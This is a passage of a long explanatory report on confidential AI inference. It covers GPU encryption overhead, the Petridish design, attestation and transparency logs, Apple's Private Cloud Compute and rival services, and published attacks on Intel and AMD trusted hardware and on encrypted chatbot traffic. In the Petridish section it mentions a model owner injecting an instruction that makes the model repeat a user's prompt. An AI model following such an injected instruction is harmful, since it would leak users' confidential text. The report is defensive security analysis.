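| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion; modified software | Under 1% |
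| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax, 229 billion; 1,024 in, 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax, 229 billion; 1,024 in, 2,048 out | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax, 229 billion; 1,024 in, 256 out | 14% |

Asad and Grunseid traced most of the slowdown on a single GPU to the software. In confidential mode, the processor took about 16 microseconds to send each instruction to the GPU, compared with 3.5 normally. One popular program sent about 185 instructions for each step in generating an answer, so the extra sending time added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Ordinary software also makes the GPU wait while the previous token is encrypted and sent back to the processor. Bundling the instructions and handling that transfer separately removed almost all of the slowdown.

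When several GPUs work together, they also encrypt the data they send each other, and software cannot remove the resulting slowdown. They exchange the most data while processing the prompt, so the slowdown is small for long answers and larger for short ones. Training involves constant exchanges between GPUs, so encryption slowed it by 10 to 13 per cent in the better configurations.

A provider that needs 1,000 GPUs to serve its users would need about 31 more to make up for a 3 per cent loss, but 176 more for a 15 per cent loss. The smaller increase is unlikely to deter a company that wants to offer confidential inference. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, which puts confidential performance at 98 per cent of normal, describes the company's own product. But the paired tests are a sound method, and they include both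 good and bad results.

Asad and Grunseid did not test models that run across several servers. These would probably lose more performance, because confidential mode prevents GPUs in different servers from exchanging data directly. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the next generation of the technology, on the company's newer Rubin hardware, as having one protected area that covers 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. That should let much larger models run without the slower, indirect exchange between servers.

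### Keeping both the prompt and the weights secret

Publishing all the software in a TEE lets users check that it does not leak their prompts, but an AI company may want to keep its model software secret. Li and colleagues designed Petridish to protect prompts even when that software is closed.

Petridish runs in one confidential virtual machine with an open-source operating system that both the users and the model owner inspect and attest. The operating system keeps each program in its own compartment and controls what the program can send over the network. The model owner's software can stay closed-source because the operating system confines it.

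The simplest arrangement would give each user a separate copy of the model in its own compartment. This would hide prompts and answers from the model owner, but it would use a lot of memory. A 13-billion-parameter model needs about 26 gigabytes, so an H100 with 80 gigabytes could hold only three copies. A trillion-parameter model would need about 2,000 gigabytes for each user.

Petridish instead splits the work between a private compartment for each user and a shared compartment run by the model owner's software. The private compartment reads the prompt and stores the intermediate results. It needs the weights to do this, but it has no network connection of its own through which a user could steal them. The shared compartment then generates the answers for all users at once.

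To choose each new token, a language model takes a weighted average of numbers computed from the earlier tokens, a step called attention. Petridish computes the average for the prompt in the private compartment and the average for the answer so far in the shared one, then combines them:

combined average = (*w*₁ × prompt average + *w*₂ × answer average) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂)

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the total weights of the prompt and the answer. Suppose a prompt has two tokens with values of 10 and 2 and weights of 3 and 1, and the answer so far has one token with a value of 6 and a weight of 4. The ordinary average is (30 + 2 + 24) ÷ 8 = 7. In Petridish, the private compartment sends only the prompt's average, 8, and its total weight, 4, to the shared compartment. The shared compartment then calculates (4 × 8 + 4 × 6) ÷ 8, which is also 7. A real model uses long lists of numbers and repeats this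 in every layer, but the split never changes the result.

In tests on one H100 with up to 32 users, Petridish answered about five times as fast as a system with a separate model for each user, but much more slowly than a shared model with no protection from its owner. Much of the delay came from passing encrypted data between the compartments through the main processor. Turning off the GPU's confidential mode cut the total time to about a third, so newer hardware with faster encrypted connections could greatly reduce the delay.

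Petridish's biggest weakness is that the model owner's software has access to the answers. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers had little success reconstructing real prompts from answers, but someone like the lawyer would still be exposed, because the answer is itself a rewrite of the secret text.

Petridish also assumes an honest-but-curious model owner. A malicious owner could insert an instruction into the answer being generated, telling the model to repeat the prompt. Li and colleagues think the private compartment could detect this from a sudden shift in the model's attention, but they did not build such a detector. Talaria, the system proposed in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, hides answers as well as prompts, but it reveals some of the model's structure to the user and also assumes an honest-but-curious owner.

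### What attestation leaves open

Attestation identifies the software in a TEE, but it doesn't show that the software is harmless. A program that sends every prompt to the model owner also has a valid measurement. Allen and colleagues limit a trusted computer's guarantee to a "correctly constructed" program, so someone has to establish that the program is.

Publishing the source code helps only if someone reads it. Xie and colleagues kept the part of their gateway that handles plaintext to 851 lines, short enough for a careful person to read in a day. When they planted ten flaws in it, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. A system that runs a whole model is much harder to check. Petridish's trusted computing base, for example, includes the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code.

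*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way to check software whose owner won't publish the source code. Automated tools examine the source code inside a TEE, which signs the results. A second attestation proves that the running program came from the same source code. The prototype used Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes in Python programs. Such a tool might well approve a program that saves prompts, because saving a file isn't a security mistake, so users would need to know what the audit had tested for.

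Some software has a legitimate reason to send information out of the TEE, such as an alert about misuse. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* describes a system that must record each disclosure in a user-readable log before delivering anything to the provider. In the test, the user and the provider received identical copies of an investigation report, which did not repeat the secret from the conversation. This logging requirement would address a weakness of customer-held monitoring, in which a provider could keep some alerts to itself.

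Encryption also leaves a request's metadata visible, such as its time and length. An operator might learn that a law firm sent a long document at midnight, three days before a trial.

Attestation makes it harder for a provider to change its conduct in secret. If a new owner or a court order led the provider to add logging to the software, the measurement would change, and a client that accepted only the old measurement would refuse to send the prompt. But providers update their software often, and each update also changes the measurement. If the client accepts whatever the provider lists as its current version, the software with logging will pass the check too.

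## Who controls the software inside confidential services

In most confidential services, the same company writes the software in the trusted execution environment (TEE), signs its updates and ships the app that checks them. Attestation lets the app check which software is running, but the company decides which software the app should accept. New owners of the company would get both the servers and the signing key, the secret used to mark software as approved, so they could approve software that keeps users' prompts.

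Several services limit this power by making every approved version of their software public. Their owners can still release software that keeps prompts, but doing so secretly would be much harder. Apple has published the most about how its system works.

### How outsiders can catch a secret version

Suppose the lawyer uses version 41 of a service, which deletes each prompt after answering it. The service's new owners write and sign version 42, which saves a copy of each prompt. If the lawyer's app accepts any version the company has signed, the owners could even switch only this lawyer to version 42.

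A transparency log is a public record of software versions whose operator can add entries but cannot remove or alter them without detection. The app sends a prompt only if the measurement of the software in the TEE appears in the log. The app therefore refuses to send the draft if the owners leave version 42 out, and if they add it, anyone watching the log sees a new version and can examine it.

Many such logs use a structure called a Merkle tree. Suppose a log has four entries, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each entry, combines the hashes of A and B into one hash and those of C and D into another, then combines those two into a single hash, the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator gives the app the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The app hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D and then with the combined hash of A and B, and checks that it gets the same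 root. Changing or deleting any entry would change the root. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The public logs of website certificates, which tell a browser that it has reached the real google.com, show that this approach can work. In September 2015, Google found in these logs a certificate for google.com that it had never asked for, which a subsidiary of the security company Symantec had issued during a test. Symantec dismissed the employees responsible, and further searches turned up thousands of other improper test certificates. The logs allowed Google to discover the problem but did not prevent it.

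A dishonest operator could keep two logs, one for the lawyer that includes version 42 and one for everybody else that does not. Each would look valid on its own. To catch this, some logs have witnesses, independent organisations that sign a new root only after confirming that the log still contains everything it did when they last signed. A commenter in the online discussion *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* praised Apple's log but hoped the company would add witnesses' signatures.

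Researchers need the program as well as its measurement to judge what a version does. If a company publishes the binary, the machine code that the processor runs, researchers can confirm that its measurement matches the log, but they have to work out what the program does from that code. Source code is much easier to read, but researchers then need a reproducible build to confirm that the company is running what it published.

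Such builds take work, because compiling the same source code twice often gives two slightly different programs. For example, the compiler may include the time or the names of folders on the developer's computer in the program. Once the developers remove these differences, anyone can compile the source code and compare the result with the log. A mismatch shows that the company has published the wrong source code or changed the program afterwards.

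Another commenter in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, who had worked on similar technology for six years, wrote that reproducible builds, attestation and logs together make it trivial to detect a range of attacks on the software supply chain. Computers can spot a mismatch automatically, but a person or a capable program still has to notice that version 42 keeps prompts. The owners could disguise this as a mistake in the code that deletes old files, and a researcher who found it might have trouble proving it was deliberate.

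The owners could also change the lawyer's app, instead of the server software, so that it no longer checks the log. Researchers can examine an app that everyone downloads, but they might never see a special version sent to one person. A web page is the easiest client to change, since the provider's server can send a different page on each visit. If an independent app store delivers the client, the provider would probably have to put the change in everyone's copy, even if it switched the change on for only one user.

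A court may demand the same thing a dishonest owner might. In February 2016, an American magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone by writing and signing a special version of its operating system for that one phone. Apple fought the order. The government dropped its demand after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court decided whether the government could force Apple to sign the software.

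### Private Cloud Compute's five requirements

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. Apple launched it in 2024 on servers it built around its own chips. In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits called the design far better than many existing ones, but described the system in the title as "not without flaws". Apple set five requirements for PCC: stateless computation, enforceable guarantees, no privileged runtime access, non-targetability and verifiable transparency.

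Stateless computation means a server uses a prompt only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards. The program that runs the model deletes the data for each request once the request is finished, and PCC regularly recycles the memory that held it. If a fault leaves something on the server's disk, restarting the server makes it unreadable, because a security chip called the Secure Enclave creates a new disk encryption key at every restart and never stores the old one. Protection against leftover files therefore depends partly on how often servers restart.

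Apple wanted its guarantees to be enforceable, so that they would rest on technology it could constrain and analyse, not on staff following rules. The user's device encrypts each request directly to the keys of particular servers. Each server runs only code on a list that Apple has signed for that server. The Secure Enclave loads the list at startup, and nobody can add to it while the server is running. The Secure Enclave also prevents anyone from copying the keys that decrypt requests.

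Apple left remote logins and debugging tools off PCC servers to rule out the privileged access that engineers normally use during repairs. The servers also have no general-purpose logging system and can send out only types of records that Apple has specified and reviewed beforehand. An engineer might see that a server is overloaded but couldn't read users' requests.

Non-targetability means an attacker cannot go after one person's requests without attacking PCC as a whole. Apple assumed a skilled attacker with physical access might break into a few servers and read the requests they were processing. The design therefore makes it hard to steer a chosen person's requests to those servers. The information used to route a request doesn't identify the person or the device. A relay run by another company hides the sender's network address, and a single-use credential shows the request is valid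 without identifying the sender.

The device encrypts each request so that only a small group of servers can decrypt it. Suppose PCC has 10,000 servers, an attacker has broken into one, and each request goes to a randomly chosen group of 20. That server could decrypt 0.2 per cent of all requests. If the lawyer sends ten requests in a day, the chance that the server could decrypt at least one is about 2 per cent, and the attacker would not know in advance which one. Apple also lets auditors test statistically whether PCC's load balancer, which proposes the servers, favours some of them.

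Before a server goes into use, Apple takes detailed images of its parts, seals it and checks it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then certifies the server's keys, and users' devices send data only to servers with valid certificates. Apple has also commissioned an outside audit of the controls on this process.

Verifiable transparency is the requirement that most limits Apple. Apple records the measurements of all PCC software in a public log, and devices encrypt requests only to servers whose software is listed in it. Apple also publishes the binaries of every version used for real requests, along with tools for running PCC software on a Mac. If new management at Apple released a version that kept prompts, it would have to list that version in the public log.

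Outsiders can read the source code for only some parts of PCC. According to SecurityWeek, these include Thimble, which enforces the log check on users' devices, and a program that filters server records to prevent accidental leaks. AppleInsider's *Apple offers private cloud compute up for a security probe* reports that the licence allows the code to be used only for analysis. Researchers have to study the rest as binaries, so they cannot rebuild the whole system from source code to compare it with the log.

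### The control Apple keeps

Apple writes PCC's software, approves its versions, certifies its servers, runs its log and makes the operating system that checks the log. It has made secret changes difficult, but users still depend on it for all of these things.

Publication can also come late. Apple promises to publish each version's software within 90 days of listing it in the log, or sooner if the relevant software updates become available. Outsiders might therefore be unable to examine a version listed on 1 March until 30 May, though it could be handling prompts in the meantime. Until then, they would know its measurement but not what it did, and they would learn only afterwards if it had kept prompts.

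PCC has also become more complicated. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which tracks changes to companies' documents, Apple expanded its PCC security guide on 7 July 2026. The record also includes the guide's new contents list, which covers image generation, speech, analysis of home security videos, and agents that use tools over several turns. The agents carry limited information from one request to the next. Some servers check other servers for the user's device, so the device no longer has to check every machine directly.

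The guide also describes settings and files that Apple can change while PCC is running. This is normal for a large service, but researchers need to know whether any setting could make approved software handle prompts differently. An appendix lists the programs that use such settings, so researchers at least know where to look.

In July 2026, the security researcher Drinor Selmanaj described a flaw in PCC's software in Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports that the flaw could let an attacker write files with full administrative rights and redirect some of the system's operating data. Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000; its rewards for PCC flaws range from $50,000 to $1 million. The find supports opening the software to outsiders. It also shows that software can appear in the log, with Apple's approval,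 and still have a serious flaw.

### Moving Private Cloud Compute into Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centres, to handle complex reasoning and agents that use tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the new models use technology from Google's Gemini family. The servers combine Intel processors, which run confidential virtual machines, with NVIDIA graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. Google owns the machines, but Apple controls the PCC software, and Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved.

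To keep Google out, Apple uses confidential virtual machines and also treats the host software underneath them as part of the trusted computing base. On an ordinary cloud server, this software belongs to the cloud company. In Apple's system, it also has to meet Apple's rules on transparency and privileged access. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the host software so that others could inspect it. Inside the system, Apple keeps the keys that identify approved software in a separate confidential virtual machine, which has no contact with data from outside.

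Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in PCC, to guard against someone tampering with a machine or swapping it for another before it reaches the data centre. The transparency log separately records software. Both records are needed because an altered machine could run genuine PCC software, and an approved machine could run the wrong software.

For any part that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent companies. A root of trust is the hardware or key on which all later checks depend. A thief who stole Intel's attestation key could sign a false report about a server, but would also need to defeat the second root of trust, such as Google's Titan chip. According to InfoQ (2026), compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone is not enough to break the chain of checks.

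The two roots of trust protect users from a failure at one supplier, but they do not stop Apple from approving bad software. They may still make it harder for Apple to cheat secretly. Apple designs the chips in its own data centres, certifies their keys and runs the machines, so it could in principle certify a false server there. In Google's data centres, Apple would also need to get false evidence from hardware made by other companies, or change the checks on users' devices.

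PCC on Google Cloud did not start with all these protections. Apple wrote that it would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set" during the summer preview, without saying which protections would come last. Preview users could not tell from the announcement how well the system protected a given request.

Apple does not appear to have announced since then that the protections are complete. It promised more technical detail, an updated security guide and a research programme with access to working PCC servers later in the year. Ivan Krstić, who leads security engineering at Apple, discussed the design at a conference in June, but the July contents list that ConductAtlas recorded has no chapter on Google Cloud. ConductAtlas judged that the July changes expanded the documentation but did not change the system, and it noted another low-severity change on 14 August. Without the promised material,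 outsiders have less information about the Google machines than about Apple's own.

Apple's extension of Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud still requires some trust in Google, which has physical possession of the machines and supplies one of the security chips. Users no longer have to rely on a promise from Google not to read their prompts, but Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) goes too far in claiming that the extension "does not transfer trust to Google Cloud".

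### How the other services divide control

Krstić's talk also set out four levels of security for cloud AI, according to Converge Digest. At level 0, users rely mainly on the company's policies. Level 1 adds a sealed environment that outsiders can audit. Level 2 adds public verification, anonymous access and non-targetability. Level 3 adds defences against tampered hardware and against attackers who infer secrets from a machine's behaviour. Apple drew up the scale, so it favours what Apple has built. But level 2 is a useful dividing line, because without non-targetability a company could pass every public inspection and still treat one person differently.

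Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 for features such as suggestions on its Pixel phones. In the launch text, which *Google Announces Its Own Version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2025) reproduces, Google promised its "most capable Gemini models" with the privacy of on-device processing. Google makes the model, the main AI chips, the server software and the client. This integration helps it run large models efficiently, but also means it would need the cooperation of few independent companies to make a secret change.

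Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 to provide AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages, without giving itself access to the messages. Meta adopted much the same requirements as Apple, including non-targetability. It said another company would keep the log of approved software, which would make it harder for Meta to show one user a false log. Phone owners usually get WhatsApp from Apple's or Google's app store, so Meta also has less control over how the app is delivered than Apple has over how an iPhone's operating system is delivered. TikTok writes the app that its users run, so the same question about the client applies to its Private Verifiable Compute.

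Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded the encrypted messaging app Signal, created Confer as a private alternative to ordinary chatbots. Confer runs open-weight models, which others can download and run themselves, so the models' developers never handle the prompts. It publishes its source code with reproducible builds and lists its releases in a public log. Outsiders can inspect more of Confer than of a closed service, but its users don't get the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

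OpenAI is the first of these companies to bring the approach to general business use of its strongest models. On 25 November 2026, Sam Altman announced that it had begun testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted outside isolated, attested hardware, and that OpenAI is adding capacity for a wider release but has not set a date. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI's product page calls the service an alpha, or early test version, and gives no price.

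凤凰网 describes the industry as moving from promising not to look at customers' data to building systems that make looking impossible. Whether OpenAI achieves this depends on who can check its software. Neither report mentions a public log, published binaries or outside monitors. If OpenAI alone decides which measurements customers should accept, it could approve a version that keeps prompts. Business customers may have an advantage over app users. The test offers API access, so a customer might be able to write its own client and decide for itself which versions to accept.

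| Service | Model owner | Machine owner | Holder of the signing key | Client | What outsiders can inspect | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCC in Apple's data centres | Apple | Apple | Apple | Apple's operating systems | Binaries, log, some source code | No, Apple's own models |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Apple, working with Google | Google | Apple | Apple's operating systems | Open-source host software; binaries and research tools promised | No, Apple's own models |
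| Google Private AI Compute | Google | Google | Google | Google's apps and devices | Technical description and a paid outside review at launch | Gemini, for selected features |
| Meta Private Processing | Meta | Meta | Meta | WhatsApp | Binaries and an outside log, as promised at launch; paid outside reviews | Meta's models, for selected features |
| Confer | Developers of open-weight models | Confer or its hosts | Confer | Confer's app | Source code, reproducible builds, log | No |
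| OpenAI Private Inference | OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Software using OpenAI's API | Attestation for customers; no public log reported | Yes, for a small group of businesses |

In all of these services except Confer, the provider, or a customer who depends on the provider's information, largely controls both the model and the client's checks. Confer gives outsiders the most source code to check, but it also controls both the server software and the client.

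### What happens when the provider changes its mind

If the new owners of a service with a good transparency log want to start keeping prompts, how much the log helps depends on how they do it.

| What the new owners do | What the design does |
|---|---|
| Announce a version that keeps prompts and list it in the log | Reveals the change but does not prevent it |
| Run a secret version without listing it | Prevents it, if the client still checks and the hardware is sound |
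| List a version that keeps prompts in a disguised way | Reveals it, but only if someone finds the code |
| Change the client so that it skips the check | Does not prevent it; outsiders may notice if everyone gets the same client |
| Close the service | Nothing |
| Move a feature to ordinary servers | Nothing |

An announced change of ownership gives users who hear about it time to leave. If the service kept nothing, the new owners also get no archive of earlier prompts.

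Services lose some of that advantage when they start to remember their users. On 23 September 2026, Google DeepMind announced a lasting memory for Google's Private AI Compute, intended to protect people's data across their devices (*Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory*). Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, described it as a plan to give assistants continuity between devices.

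Stored memory is useful to someone who starts a task on a phone and finishes it on a laptop. But if future software can decrypt that memory, a bad version of the software could expose years of information instead of only the next prompt. Users would therefore need to know which versions can get the decryption key, and whether Google could extend that access without their consent.

A hidden change is riskier for the owners. To keep it out of the log, they would have to alter the client, defeat the hardware or persuade other companies to help. They could log the new version and hope nobody understood it, but the evidence would stay in the log, and a researcher might find it years later. That risk would deter a healthy company more than one about to go bankrupt.

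A log cannot stop a company from withdrawing a service. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud backups and other stored files, to new users in the United Kingdom. The government had reportedly demanded access to encrypted data. Apple withdrew the feature openly instead of secretly weakening the encryption, and told existing users that they would eventually have to turn it off to keep using iCloud.

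Moving one feature off a confidential service is less conspicuous than closing the service. A company could keep using its confidential service for message summaries but send requests for a new, more popular assistant to ordinary servers. Apple already lets some requests go outside PCC. Since December 2024, Siri has been able to pass questions to ChatGPT. It asks permission by default, but users can turn off these permission requests. Apple's devices can produce a report of the requests they have sent to PCC, so users can check whether a feature still uses it.

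## Attacks on confidential hardware by whoever owns the machine

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is supposed to keep out the company that runs the machine. That company's technicians can open any server, so the protection has to hold even if someone attaches equipment to the circuit board, but Intel and AMD do not promise that it will. In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers defeated both companies' protections with devices that cost less than $1,000, and sometimes with software alone.

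### What the chipmakers promise

AMD responded to one of these attacks in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It said it planned no fix, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, its technology for confidential virtual machines. Intel took the same position on its own products in *TEE.fail* (2025).

Valamehr (2026), in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, an Intel post, writes that TDX is meant to protect sensitive work "even against compromised hypervisors or malicious insiders". This is broader than Intel's stated limits unless the insider never touches the hardware. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model" such hardware is supposed to address. The chipmakers can fairly tell a bank worried about burglars that data centres have locks and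 guards, but this does not help a user worried about the cloud company, because the guards work for that company.

The weakness arose because Intel gave up some security guarantees to make it practical to protect much more memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's earlier protection for personal computers covered 512 megabytes, while the server version covers up to a terabyte. The encryption became deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, and an observer can learn to recognise values without decrypting them. The processor also can no longer detect whether it is reading the latest data or an old copy. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

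### Four physical attacks

The four best-known recent attacks all use an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The attacker must also control the server's software, which a cloud company already does.

WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks published in autumn 2025, work on DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap records memory traffic, and SC Media reports that within 45 minutes it extracted an attestation key, the secret a chip uses to sign its reports. Battering RAM alters what the processor reads. KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work on Battering RAM, says its device costs under 50 euros.

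TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that were up to date and had Intel's trusted status.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device, built from $159 of parts, that someone can install in minutes. After that single visit, the attacker works entirely through software. On Intel TDX, the researchers read a protected virtual machine's memory, then restored the original data so the machine showed no sign of tampering. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that they demonstrated this only in TDX's default mode. Intel's stronger,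 optional mode blocks that part of the attack but still lets a false machine forge its attestation.

| Attack | Products affected | Equipment cost | What it exposed | Chipmakers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | Protected memory | Out of scope for both |
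| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope for both |
| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Protected memory and forged attestation on TDX; integrity of protected machines on AMD | Researchers told both in advance |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects individual programs instead of whole virtual machines. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will retire SGX in favour of TDX, but the two most recent attacks also work on TDX.

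### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a stolen prompt

Obtaining an attestation key is more damaging than reading a single prompt, because an attacker with the key can make an unprotected machine look genuine and collect every prompt sent to it.

Suppose the lawyer's app accepts only version 41 of a service, which deletes prompts and appears in a public log. A dishonest cloud company takes the key from one of its servers. It then sets up an ordinary machine that saves everything, and uses the key to sign a false report that the machine runs version 41. The app checks the signature, finds version 41 in the log and sends the draft. The log doesn't prevent this, because its entry for version 41 is accurate but the machine is running different software.

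Stealing the Intel key also undermines the GPU's protection. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own, using the stolen key to hide the mismatch. They then ran AI workloads without any protection.

A user's data may reach a compromised server even if no key has been stolen. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with ordinary web encryption. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection. None stopped an attacker from showing the client a genuine server while the client encrypted its data to a compromised one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, among other systems.

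### How users find out, and how chipmakers revoke keys

A forged report looks valid, so the user gets no warning. Users are more likely to learn of the attack from a researcher, a whistleblower or the chipmaker. An app could detect that the same chip appeared to be serving thousands of people at once, but only if someone compared the certificates that many users received. The owner could avoid detection this way by stealing keys from several chips.

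The chipmaker can revoke a chip's certificate only if it learns that the chip's key has leaked. Once it does, apps that check the revocation list will refuse the chip, but revocation does not protect prompts that users have already sent.

Flaws in firmware, the software built into the chip, are easier to deal with. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities, one of which let the host's software fully compromise a protected virtual machine. Intel sent customers fixes between September and December 2025, before public disclosure on 10 February 2026. It planned to follow the fixes with TCB Recovery, which lets clients check whether a machine has the latest updates and decide whether to trust it again. If the provider writes the client, it makes that decision for the user.

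AMD ties each attestation key to a firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how. Every chip has a secret number, the root seed, and repeatedly hashes it to produce the key material for each version. In simplified form:

key material for version *v* = the root seed hashed (255 − *v*) times

Firmware version 10 gets secret material that has been hashed 245 times, and version 9 gets the same material hashed 246 times. Hashing version 10's material once more gives version 9's, but nobody can reverse the hash to get version 10's from version 9's. A thief who broke the old firmware therefore cannot forge reports for the new one after an update.

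A firmware update can restore trust in a chip only if the chip's root seed is still secret. Shen and Qin extracted the seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. They could then forge attestation reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD had not yet released. Clients would have to reject any chip whose seed has leaked, or the whole generation if they cannot tell which chips are affected. AMD acknowledged the first stage of the attack and issued a security brief. Newer AMD processors block that stage with an additional check.

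To defend against physical attacks, Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. Some blockchain projects, which let strangers join with their own machines, have started checking where the hardware is. Apple's ledger of the Google machines in Private Cloud Compute (PCC) has a similar purpose. A location check is a good defence against strangers who run their own servers, but proof that a machine is in a Google data centre doesn't protect the user from Google.

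### Attacks through software alone

A cloud company can also learn prompts without opening a server. Before a language model reads a prompt, a program called a tokeniser looks up each word or part of a word in a table and replaces it with a number. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that software on the host could watch which parts of memory the tokeniser used and reconstruct the prompt from them, without decrypting anything. Protecting the GPU does not prevent this, because the tokeniser runs on the main processor. The attack worked on all three generations of Intel server chips tested.

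Intel replied to *TDXRay* (2026) that developers can prevent the leak by following its guidance on writing software inside the TEE. Hornetz and colleagues built such a fix, a tokeniser whose memory use looks the same for every prompt, and found the slowdown acceptable. They had notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. Users still have to find out whether a service has adopted a fix.

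Researchers have also found serious software attacks on AMD's protection. *Mior* (2026) describes one that lets a malicious host read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports. Another, *SKYFALL*, recovers data from protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. AMD assigned it the vulnerability number CVE-2026-40671.

*PAGE404* (2026) found leaks between customers sharing one GPU on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, even when NVIDIA's partitioning feature was supposed to isolate them. Partitioning is separate from NVIDIA's confidential mode, so this result does not show that the confidential mode fails, but it gives customers with sensitive prompts a reason to pay for a whole GPU.

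### What encrypted traffic reveals

Anyone who carries the encrypted traffic, including the cloud company, can see the size and timing of each message. Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time, which produces a distinctive pattern.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), worked out the length of each token in an AI assistant's answer from the sizes of the encrypted messages that carried it, then trained a language model to guess the text from those lengths. They accurately reconstructed 29 per cent of answers and identified the topic of 55 per cent. Some providers responded by adding random padding or sending several tokens together.

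McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft researchers, showed in *Whisper Leak* that packet sizes and timing could still reveal a conversation's topic. They tested 28 models, with money laundering as the target topic. For many of the models, they could identify at least 5 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms, even when there were 10,000 other conversations for each target. At that rate, an observer watching a million conversations, 100 of them about money laundering, could identify at least five. This could pick out a few people for closer surveillance, but it is little use for reading a particular lawyer's draft.

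OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random text of varying length to their streamed answers. McDonald and Bar Or found that padding, grouping tokens and inserting dummy messages each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely. In a confidential service, the TEE itself has to add the padding, because if a front-end server adds it later, the cloud company can still see the original sizes.

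### Careless employees, compelled providers and determined owners

Confidential hardware protects well against careless employees. An engineer who opens the wrong log or copies a server's memory during a repair gets only encrypted data, and installing an interposer takes deliberate effort. A technician who wants to steal prompts is more dangerous, but needs control of the host software as well as physical access to the server. A company can reduce that risk by giving the two kinds of access to different people.

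In its PCC servers at Google, Apple makes the second part harder by making the host software follow Apple's own rules, so it does not rely solely on confidential computing. This is a stronger defence than waiting for chipmakers to fix each flaw, because all the attacks on protected virtual machines described above depend on control of the host software.

De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement among the ways an attacker might reach a server. How easily a compelled provider could read one person's requests depends largely on whether it can send them to a machine it has chosen. On an ordinary confidential service, the provider could alter one server and send all the lawyer's requests there. Non-targetability makes this much harder. In the earlier example of 10,000 servers and random groups of 20, the provider would need to compromise about 340 servers to have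 an even chance of decrypting the lawyer's next request. The parts for 340 DDRop devices would cost only about $54,000, but 340 secret visits to working servers would be hard to hide. The provider would also have to work out which request came from the lawyer.

The same property limits some other hardware leaks. Trail of Bits gives the example of LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one user of a vulnerable GPU read a language model's answers to another user. An attacker can use it against a chosen person only if they can get onto the same machine as that person.

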